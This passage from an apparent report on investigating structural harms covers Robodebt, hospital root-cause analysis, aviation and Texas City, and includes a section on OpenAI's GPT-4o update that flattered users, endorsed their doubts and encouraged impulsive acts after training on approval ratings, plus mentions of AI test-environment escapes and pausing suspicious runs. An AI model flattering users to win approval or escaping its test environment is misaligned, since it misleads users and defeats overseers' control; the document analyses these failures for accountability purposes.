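The NRC defends cutting inspection hours on the grounds that American plants have become safer since it introduced the system in 2000, and that inspectors can concentrate on the greater risks. If the hours it cuts were producing few findings, the cuts will affect the counts less than in this example. But the NRC has also changed how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor, so anyone who compares findings from before and after 2026 will have trouble telling whether the industry became safer or was inspected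 less closely. Publishing findings per thousand hours of inspection would remove part of the difficulty.

The tags may be getting less informative too. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2025) defined a cross-cutting "aspect" as a specific trait within one of the three areas, but the 2026 edition defines only the area. Inspectors can still consult the list of aspects, but a plant with 20 findings in "human performance" might be short of staff, have bad manuals or plan its work poorly, and the total alone doesn't show which.

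### From a pattern to a cause

According to an older edition of the NRC's guidance, an accumulation of tags may indicate a weak safety culture, but the NRC does not treat it as proof. A theme is a reason for officials to review the plant's own analysis of causes, and a persistent issue is a reason to send someone to study the plant's culture. Drug regulators treat signals in much the same way.

Detecting a pattern and explaining it require different evidence. The vaccine test showed that young men were over-represented among the reports, but not why the vaccine affected their hearts. In the mortgage data, a group might have been refused more often because of a biased formula, or because its members had shorter credit histories or asked for larger loans. Even the NRC's tags, which identify causes, record an inspector's judgement of each case, and a hundred such judgements could all contain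 the same mistake.

Dai and colleagues' test can still help with structural causes if the analyst groups organisations by the suspected condition. One suggestion is that police forces make wrongful arrests because they use facial recognition without written rules. If forces without rules ran 30% of all searches but accounted for 60% of the known wrongful arrests, the ratio would be 2. If journalists were at most 25% more likely to discover a wrongful arrest by one of these forces than the average wrongful arrest, these forces' searches would be at least 1.6 times as likely as the average search to lead to a wrongful arrest.

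That would be much better evidence than any single arrest, but forces without rules may also be poorer and have less time to check a match, in which case a written rule would not help much. An analyst could compare forces with similar budgets, or check whether the rate falls further in forces that adopt a rule, as Fargo's did, than it does elsewhere. Either comparison needs the number of searches each force runs, which nobody now collects. One force's record would not be enough either. If 1 search in 5,000 led to a wrongful arrest, a force that ran 1,000 searches a year would wait five years on average for its first, with or without a rule.

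## Investigating harm that has no single event

Some harm never produces an event to investigate. A system may do a little damage to a great many people, or serious damage while working exactly as its owners intended. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases tend to miss such harm. To study it, an investigator has to examine a practice instead of an accident.

### How such an inquiry begins

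Complaints about a practice may accumulate until an authority investigates, or a statistical comparison may show that one group fares worse than others. An auditor may test the system and find it unreliable. A court may decide one person's case on grounds that apply to thousands. The EU AI Act should eventually add to the statistical evidence, because Article 72 requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, although it does not specify how to analyse the results.

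Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on benefits, had nearly every kind of trigger for an investigation. There were many complaints and press reports by the end of 2016, and two court cases forced the government to change course in 2019. But a full inquiry didn't begin until 2022, when a Senate committee called for one in the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022) and a newly elected government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, that August.

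Unlike a crash, a harmful practice has no single place, time or short list of people involved, so somebody has to choose what period to investigate, which affected people to include and how far up the hierarchy to look. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had a broad remit covering the scheme's origins, design and results, its use of debt collectors and the handling of concerns about it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later covered only six people and a few episodes in 2015, 2017 and 2018. It could agree that the scheme was serious maladministration and still clear four of the six, because it was investigating corruption.

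The investigator needs to measure the harm, usually by comparing the system's decisions with correct ones, rather than build a second-by-second timeline. The investigator also needs a dated record of who made each choice and what that person knew at the time. For Robodebt, the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses.

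### How Robodebt produced debts

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits declare their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Employers gave the tax office a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two sets of figures. If they differed and the person did not explain why, its program divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

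Suppose a woman receives benefits for 13 fortnights of the year while out of work, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the program averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the program calculates an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight she was out of work, or $5,850 in all. A 10% penalty brings the demand to $6,435.

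She could disprove the debt with payslips, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. According to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but its officers had reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and checked with employers where necessary. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. The original plan was to work through 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years.

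The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion. According to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. That loss excludes the further $475 million in compensation that the Federal Court approved in June 2026, described in Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

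### The warnings

Most of the people who warned about averaging explained that an annual total cannot show what someone earned in a given fortnight.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it | In March 2015 the proposal went to Cabinet with no mention of averaging and a statement that it needed no new law |
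| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manually calculated ones | It pressed on with the proposal |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilots did not respond, so most cases were likely to end in averaging | A draft brief for the head of the department went no further |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told superiors that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
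| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false account of it |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised that averaging was not permissible | Social Services left the advice in draft |
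| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The commission attributed the scheme's survival largely to conditions inside the government. Officials knew that ministers wanted savings. They felt they had to "just get it done", so doubts about the proposal went unspoken or unheard. Projected savings were a fundamental reason the proposal entered the 2015 budget before it was ready.

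The legal safeguards failed partly because of how the departments used their lawyers. A budget form included a field for whether a proposal needed legislation, but did not make clear what legal question the answer covered. In 2017 a Social Services lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice wrote new advice that contradicted it, and the commission found that a colleague had pressured her. Lawyers also left unwelcome advice in draft, where senior officials might never see it.

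The commission described a culture in Human Services that discouraged bad news. In 2017 the consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report, and the commission concluded that the head of the department decided not to take delivery of it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed with the royal commission about some individuals. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The royal commission had concluded that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. But the anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his department's advice and had never told officials to avoid legislation.

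Both bodies nevertheless criticised the rushed timetable and the pressure on staff. Their agreement suggests that investigators can identify a damaging condition without first settling how much each person knew. However, the two bodies shared much of the same evidence, so their findings do not independently confirm each other.

### What separate complaints could have shown

A complaint could establish that one debt was wrong, and sometimes why. In several cases, tribunal members set debts aside because averaging could not prove them. Human Services then followed the tribunal's order for that person but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn of them.

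Complaints could not show how many debts were wrong, because many people paid without complaining. The official figures did not show this either. Human Services said that about 80% of its letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, but the 80% included people who had merely failed to disprove a debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging.

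Better analysis of the complaints would have helped. The test that Dai and colleagues proposed could have shown whether people with irregular earnings complained disproportionately often, if somebody had thought to group complainants by earnings pattern. But the test could not have revealed the 2014 legal advice, or why Cabinet never saw it.

The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. Such deaths may have prompted internal reviews of the individual cases, but neither department reviewed the scheme's overall practice of raising inaccurate debts.

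### What carries over to AI

Robodebt involved no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand, so it is a poor guide to some problems with AI. A learned model may make different mistakes for different people, change with each update, and belong to a supplier who will not explain it. Finding its errors may take thousands of test cases, whereas one payslip could expose Robodebt's income averaging.

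The decisions around the program carry over much better. Human Services removed the officers who used to check each case, made the public responsible for finding errors, and committed itself to savings that depended on both changes. An organisation could do the same with a sophisticated model. Robodebt also casts doubt on the hope that understandable systems will be safe. The department's own staff had found the flaw before the scheme began, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

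The law played a different part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Robodebt. The Dutch tax authority demanded full repayment from parents over small errors and used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Better legal advice might have stopped Robodebt, but Dutch officials could cite the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

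Both scandals involved political pressure to pursue fraud, a heavy burden of proof on families and disregard for internal warnings. In its 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. Still, two cases that went badly can't show how often the same pressures lead to a fair scheme.

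### The flattering chatbot

The harm from an overly flattering version of GPT-4o had no single date because it was spread across the conversations of a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. The model praised people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Few individual replies would have looked like an incident. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it the next day.

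OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model sycophantic. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this addition, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

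Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none that could affect a launch measured flattery.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics.
- Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that it felt slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and did not explicitly identify flattery.
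- A small share of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it.

OpenAI decided to launch because users liked the model, even though testers were uneasy about it. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also used to train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on such ratings, so the result was weak evidence against the testers' doubts. Those doubts may also have been more than a matter of taste. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models already prohibited flattery.

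The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). OpenAI is unusually candid about the evidence, but does not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or whether anyone proposed waiting. It also does not mention competitors, revenue or a launch date. The A/B test also tracked how much people used the model, which matters commercially as well as to users, but OpenAI does not explain how much weight it gave this measure.

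None of this shows that commercial pressure caused the launch. Managers with no deadline might also have trusted a favourable user test over testers' vague unease. An investigator could look at the company's other releases for evidence. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If testers had expressed similar doubts about all five, managers had some reason to discount them. If managers had delayed earlier updates over such doubts but not this one, the investigator should ask what had changed.

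### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | What it can show | Cost | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | Who knew what, and why warnings had no effect | Tens of millions of dollars for a large one | Years, often after the practice has ended | It depends on political will and covers one case |
| Algorithm audit | How often a system errs, and for whom | Low if records exist, high if auditors must create test cases | Weeks or months | It tests too few cases, or ignores how people use the results |
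| Prevalence survey | How many people a harm affects, including those who never complained | Moderate, and higher if researchers verify each case | Months | People do not respond, or do not know they were harmed |
| Platform data | What happens across real use | Low for the company, high for outsiders without access | Days for the company, much longer for outsiders | The company chooses what to count and publish |
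| Safety-culture survey | Whether staff feel able to raise concerns | Low | Weeks, or years for a trend | Frightened staff give safe answers |
| Digital Services Act assessment | What a large platform regards as its risks and remedies | The platform pays, including for an outside audit | Yearly, with publication later still | The platform judges itself and may list remedies without measuring harm |

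The cheapest kind of investigation can find a fault years before the most expensive kind explains it. Human Services' 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts was in effect an algorithm audit, and it found the fault before the scheme existed. The royal commission, with a budget of about $30 million according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), was still needed to explain why that finding had made no difference.

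Audits and surveys need enough cases. If the biased hiring tool described earlier passed 28% of one group and 30% of the other, an audit of 1,000 applicants from each group would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant gap. For an 80% chance, the auditor would need about 8,000 from each. Robodebt's errors were so common that a much smaller study would have been enough. Recalculating a random sample of 400 averaged debts from payslips would have given the share that were wrong to within five percentage points.

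Company data can reveal harm sooner than any of these. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise its mistake, and estimates of how chatbots respond to users at risk of self-harm also depend on its figures. But outsiders see such data only when a company publishes it or a law gives them access.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a report on a lasting condition. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must do this even if no specific event has occurred. The first assessments were due in August 2023 and became public in November 2024. But the assessments focus on how a service affects society, and a platform can describe the effects of its recommendation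 algorithm without discussing the growth target that shaped it.

### Can an investigator blame anything?

A sceptic might argue that without an event, an investigator can blame almost any condition that was present. Budget pressure, a bad culture and public hostility to people on benefits all existed while Robodebt ran, and all sound plausible as causes. Crash investigators face the same temptation, but they can at least rule out anything that could not have affected the crash.

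An investigator can set a similar limit by asking what the evidence would look like if the proposed cause had not mattered. Officials maintained that they had changed the Robodebt proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns. If they had given up averaging, the expected savings should have fallen sharply, since staff would have had to check each case. But the estimate fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion, and the number of planned reviews did not change. These figures are good evidence because a large drop would have supported the officials' account. The royal commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped.

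The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered it very likely that competent, independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision would have stopped the scheme or forced a change in the law. Eight weeks after receiving the Solicitor-General's advice in 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging, which supports this view. But pressure from a court case was also growing by then, and earlier legal advice had changed nothing. The evidence better supports the claim that the scheme would probably have failed if Cabinet had seen the advice.

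The commission's criticism of political rhetoric about welfare is harder to test. The commission says such rhetoric is neither recent nor confined to one party, so it cannot alone explain why the scheme began in 2015. The rhetoric may have made complaints easier to dismiss, but to show that, investigators would have to compare them with complaints about programs whose users attract more sympathy.

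Budget pressure raises Rose's problem of a cause that every case shares. Robodebt was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget, and the commission accepted that tight deadlines were common. An auditor could count how many of the other 50 went to Cabinet without a legal warning that officials already had, then repeat the count for budgets with less demanding savings targets.

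## Turning findings into change

Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned before Robodebt began that income averaging might not be lawful, but the scheme went ahead anyway. An accurate finding prevents harm only after someone chooses a remedy, carries it out and checks that it worked. Hospitals, airlines and refineries have tried to do this for decades, with mixed results.

### What hospitals got from root-cause analysis

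Health care has the most direct evaluations. Since 1997, the body that accredits American hospitals has required them to do a root-cause analysis after their most serious incidents. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined all 302 analyses that one large teaching hospital in New York State conducted between 2001 and 2008. For each analysis, a team of six to eight staff typically met once or twice, interviewed the people involved and agreed on a report.

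The teams proposed remedies in only 106 of the 302 cases. Of the 499 remedies, 100 were training, 98 were changes to a process and 76 were reminders of an existing policy. Only 24 were changes to the physical surroundings and 23 to the computer systems. The same kinds of incident kept happening. Surgical teams left an object inside a patient 25 times in the eight years. After one case involving a sponge, the investigators decided that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

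These repeats don't prove that the analyses failed. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 forgotten objects, or about three a year, is roughly one in 11,000 operations. That is too few to show a trend, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the analyses.

*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses across the health system of the Australian state of Victoria by how likely each was to work and to last. It rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the analyses had no strong recommendation.

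More recent investigators have done no better. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) studied 300 investigations from three Australian states and rated 6% of the recommendations strong. Almost all the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, but 47% of the causes they identified concerned the people involved, and only 2% concerned anything outside the health service, such as government budgets.

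There is much more evidence about what investigators recommend than about what happens to patients afterwards. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies, including those by Kellogg and Hibbert, and found that none fully reported whether incidents had recurred. In one study, local managers judged that 84% of the actions taken had made things better or much better, but managers have an incentive to rate their own remedies favourably.

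*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) offers several explanations for the poor results. Hospitals usually rely on local staff rather than trained accident investigators, and give them a deadline that makes the report feel like the end of the job. Teams may stop at a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes beyond the hospital's control, such as a supplier's badly designed equipment. The paper also cites estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the actions they agree on.

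Their best example is a cataract operation in which a patient received the wrong lens. The investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

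### Weak and strong remedies

The grades in these studies come from a scale used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. The scale ranks remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Strength | What changes | Hospital example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | What staff know or are told | Training, a warning poster, a double check | Training detectives to treat a face match only as a lead |
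| Medium | The aids and staffing that people work with | A checklist, a software improvement, more nurses | A checklist of the other evidence a detective needs before seeking a warrant |
| Strong | The equipment or process itself | A record system that blocks junior staff from changing alarm limits | Case software that will not create a warrant request from a match alone |

Fargo's new policy on facial recognition would rank low on this scale. A supervisor's approval is a kind of double check, which Lea and colleagues class as weak, and the ban on using other departments' systems works only if detectives obey it. OpenAI's promises after the Hugging Face breach vary more in strength. Tighter isolation of its test machines would be strong, but the new rule on pausing suspicious runs is weak unless the software does the pausing.

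The ranking is plausible, but Lea and colleagues warn that it has little empirical support, most of it from industries outside health care. Its grades can also depend on wording, since they count a new policy as weak and an improved one as medium. There is also some evidence against the ranking. *Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety*, a 2025 review, cites before-and-after research in which suicide rates among patients fell after services trained staff and introduced new policies.

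The scale also doesn't measure how far a remedy addresses underlying causes. A guard on a dangerous machine is a strong remedy, but a company that left the guard off to save money may do the same with the next machine. Changing how the company sets its maintenance budget could protect every machine it owns, but an analyst might well code that change as a new policy and rate it weak.

#### A remedy with outcome data

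The best evidence for strong remedies comes from psychiatric wards run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2006 a department committee wrote a checklist of physical hazards that patients could use to kill themselves. Mills and Watts report in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that staff at 113 facilities found 7,642 hazards and had dealt with 5,834 of them (76%) by the end of the first year.

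That figure measures the hospitals' work, not whether it saved anyone. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) reports the suicides on the wards from 2000 to 2015. Before the checklist, there were 4.2 per 100,000 admissions. The rate later fell to 0.74, a drop of 82%, according to *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, a summary by SPRC, an American suicide prevention centre. From 2011 to 2015, there was one suicide across about 150 hospitals.

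Part of that drop comes from the choice of denominator. The same sources give rates per million days of care, which fell from 2.72 to 0.69, or 75%. Dividing one rate by the other implies that the average stay shortened from about 15 days to 11, so patients were at risk for less time per admission. The fall is still very large. Without a comparison group, better treatment might explain some of it, but the improvement lasted for years, whereas the effects of training often wear off.

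Investigation's share of the credit is less clear, because the hospitals removed hazards from every ward they inspected, whether or not anyone had died there. That is quite different from waiting for a death, investigating it and fixing one ward.

### England's new framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) has made the largest recent attempt to improve on root-cause analysis. Its old rules, the Serious Incident Framework, required hospitals to investigate every incident above a threshold. *Closing investigations*, a 2025 study of the policy, explains that this threshold depended mainly on how bad the outcome was. Staff had 60 working days to produce a full report on a complex case. Reviewers found that many reports were poor and led to little learning.

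According to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026), the NHS introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 because most people involved agreed that the old rules did not encourage learning. The framework became compulsory in autumn 2023. Organisations can now choose which incidents to investigate in depth, which should leave more time for improvements. Investigators are also told to examine how the parts of a service interact and to involve patients and families.

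Early results are mixed. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one large mental health organisation. The new reports were better at involving families and at looking beyond individual mistakes. But 89% of their remedies were administrative, such as training and revised procedures, compared with 82% before.

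The share of remedies that were stronger than administrative fell, but their number rose, from 10 of 57 in the old reports to 15 of 136 in the new ones. But the organisation had produced 28 full reports in the earlier year and only seven in the later one. If the seven old reports that Challinor and colleagues sampled were typical, all 28 would have contained about 40 of these stronger remedies. However, the framework is meant to shift effort away from investigations, and the study did not count improvements made elsewhere. The new reports also dealt only with homicides and other non-accidental deaths, which may be harder to prevent by redesigning a ward. Challinor and colleagues did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

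Expert investigators have the same difficulty. England has a national body, independent of hospitals and regulators, that investigates risks across the health service. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 of the body's recommendations from 2021 and 2022 and rated 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong, although the investigators had used methods such as AcciMap.

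Interviews helped explain why. The investigators cannot order anyone to act, so they consult the organisations that will receive a recommendation, and they admitted softening some that these organisations called unachievable. The recipients complained that recommendations came without costs or a business case. One said they were "drowning" in recommendations from different bodies, and that some ended up in the bin. An investigator reported spending half the time working out whom to speak to. Peerally and colleagues acknowledge that a national recommendation for a new policy might still lead to stronger action in a hospital, but they did not track whether any did.

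The problem therefore seems to go beyond method. An AI investigator with full access to a laboratory could produce an excellent account of how the laboratory is managed and then recommend that the company "review its processes", because that is all the company will accept.

### How airlines choose and check remedies

American aviation has the most impressive safety record of the fields AI researchers cite. In 1997, after several major crashes, the aviation regulator (the FAA), airlines, manufacturers and unions set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% within ten years.

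The team started with accident reports. Its analysts group past crashes by type, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and look for problems that recur. They estimate how likely each possible remedy would have been to prevent each crash, and weigh this against the remedy's cost. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a cockpit warning about high ground would have had a 90% chance of preventing a crash that killed 100 people. If every airliner had the warning, the analysts would expect it to save 90 lives in a repeat of that crash. If only half had it, they would expect 45. Because the expected benefit depends on adoption, the team has a reason to track how many airlines have adopted a remedy, and not just whether it has recommended one.

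Since 2007 the team has also used data from ordinary flights, which airlines pool with voluntary staff reports through an FAA programme. Analysts may see that approaches to one airport often set off warnings about high ground, even though nobody has crashed there. After the airlines or the FAA make a change, the analysts can check whether the warnings become less common, so they don't have to wait for a crash to find out whether the change worked.

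The FAA reports that the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and attributes this to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Investigation therefore cannot account for the whole decline. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before the team existed. Fatal crashes are so rare that one large accident can change the rate for a whole period, so a comparison that starts just after a few bad years will exaggerate any improvement.

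Good data can also go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined existing records of about 944,000 commercial flights at the airport since October 2021. It found that an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, including 85 times when they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport only after the collision.

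AI developers could copy the team's procedure, but they lack several things that make it work:

- **Standard equipment.** Airliners of one model are much alike, so a remedy for one should work on the others. A developer may change an AI model from one month to the next, and customers add their own instructions and tools.
- **Recorders.** The law requires airliners to carry them. AI companies decide for themselves how much to log, and may delete it within weeks.
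- **Known traffic.** The FAA knows how many flights there are, so it can calculate rates. Few AI companies publish how often people use a system for a given purpose.

Governments could require logs and usage figures, and developers could agree to share them. Standardizing equipment would be much harder, and a remedy that works for one chatbot may need testing again on the next.

### A structural finding at Texas City

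Most of the aviation team's remedies concern equipment, procedures and training. The aftermath of an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows what can happen when investigators blame budgets and directors instead.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack that was open to the air, shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180.

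The US Chemical Safety Board is an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents and cannot fine anyone. Its 2007 report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, traced the disaster to decisions made far above the workers who had overfilled the tower.

Budget cuts were part of the explanation. BP had asked for a 25% cut in fixed costs after it merged with the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, and for another 25% for 2005, although much of the equipment was in poor repair. General budget pressure is hard to connect to one explosion, but the Board found a specific link. In 2002, engineers had proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, and the company chose a cheaper option. A flare would probably have prevented the explosion or made it much less severe, which is the kind of evidence a counterfactual test requires.

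**Injury rates** had given managers false comfort. In 2004 the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, even though three workers died there that year. Such rates mostly reflect common accidents like slips and falls, and they don't reflect a hazard like an overfilled tower until it explodes and injures someone. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, which were a better warning. An AI company could make a similar mistake by treating a fall in user complaints as evidence that its test environments are secure.

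BP's board of directors had no member responsible for checking how well the company was preventing major accidents. The Chemical Safety Board recommended appointing a director with expertise in refineries and the prevention of such accidents.

#### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation | Sent to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trailers away from dangerous equipment | American Petroleum Institute, an industry body | New guidance in 2007 |
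| Inspect refineries more thoroughly | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator | A national inspection programme from 2007 |
| Commission an independent review of safety culture | BP | A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker reported in January 2007 |
| Develop better measures than injury rates | American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers union | A standard in 2010, after the union had withdrawn from the drafting |
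| Require a safety review before mergers, staff cuts or budget cuts | OSHA | A memorandum in 2009 on how the existing rule applied to such changes, not a new rule |

Moving a trailer is cheap and clearly works, and the industry had new guidance within two years. The recommendation that most directly addressed budget cuts led only to a memorandum. One case can't show that structural recommendations always do worse, but it fits the English investigators' experience of having to soften expensive recommendations.

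In 2005 BP also agreed with OSHA to pay $21 million and correct hazards at the refinery. In October 2009, OSHA proposed a further fine of $87 million, much of it for 270 cases in which the agency said BP had not made the promised corrections. BP disputed this, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for those cases.

In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The presidential commission on the disaster recorded that managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. This suggests that three years after the Board's report, people at BP still took comfort from a low injury rate. The blowout does not show that the remedies at Texas City failed, because drilling is a different business from refining.

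### Following up a recommendation

Hospitals have worked out a routine for following up. *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, a society of American hospital risk managers, advises staff to make sure the owner of each action knows about it. They should then meet within 60 days of the final analysis meeting to review progress and, if necessary, design new actions. They should also take unfinished actions to more senior people, look for repeat incidents, and check that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months.

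Peerally and Sutton's team recommend something similar for national bodies. Each recommendation would have a named senior owner, supported by a team with the authority and money to act, and the organisation would report its progress after a set interval, such as 12 months.

An AI company could use the same elements. This table applies them to an invented finding that staff at a laboratory let suspicious test runs continue because stopping one would delay a launch.

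| Element | A weak version | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The on-call engineer | The executive who controls both the tests and the launch date |
| Deadline | "As soon as practicable" | Before tests of the next model begin |
| Evidence of completion | An email saying that the new rule is in force | Logs of an unannounced drill in which the run stopped |
| Measure of effect | The number of staff trained | Time from first warning to stop, and escapes per 1,000 test runs |

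The seniority of the person responsible for a finding matters most when the cause is structural. An engineer can fix an alert but can't move a launch date, so a company that assigns the whole finding to an engineer has in effect decided to keep the date.

An organisation can meet its deadline and produce its evidence without reducing the risk. The hospital with the wrong lens seems to have done much of what it had planned, but the plan did nothing to keep a second lens out of the room. A recommendation marked "closed" may not have been carried out either. The Chemical Safety Board closes some recommendations because the recipient has done what it asked, and others as "unacceptable" because the recipient has refused or never replied. Treating every closed recommendation as a success would therefore include refusals.

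Serious events are usually too rare to show whether a remedy works. A laboratory that averages one major breach every two years has about a 61% chance of getting through the next year without one, even if its remedies achieve nothing. Escapes that staff catch early are more common and so more informative, provided the laboratory watches its tests as closely as before. Drills have one further advantage, because the laboratory knows exactly how many warnings it planted and can count how many its staff missed.

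### Which practices have outcome data behind them

Removing hazards from psychiatric wards has the most direct support, because suicide rates were measured before and after and the fall was too large to dismiss. Aviation's combination of accident reports, routine data and checks on adoption comes next. Aviation deaths have fallen, but nobody can separate the team's contribution from the effects of better aircraft and new rules.

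Accreditors and governments have required hospitals to do root-cause analysis for decades without good evidence that it reduces harm. Named owners, deadlines and closure meetings are sensible, and the English interviews show what happens without an owner, but none of the hospital studies tested whether adding these things makes patients safer, or whether a better-informed board of directors prevents accidents. These practices may still help. Root-cause analysis is hard to test because a hospital could hardly stop investigating deaths for an experiment.

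AI developers could test some remedies much more easily than hospitals can. A laboratory could switch on an automatic pause for a random half of its test runs and compare the number of escapes in each half. It could also replay an old failure with the new safeguard in place, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Neither method would work for a change to the company's budget or its board. Researchers would instead need to compare incident rates from companies that made the change and companies that did not.

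## What structural reporting would require

Current AI reporting laws collect almost no evidence about how companies make decisions. A *structural report* would use such evidence to describe a lasting condition, such as a habit of shortening tests before a launch, and its effects across many cases. Existing proposals cover only parts of a system for producing these reports, and the rest has to come from what worked or failed in other fields.

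### How far existing proposals go

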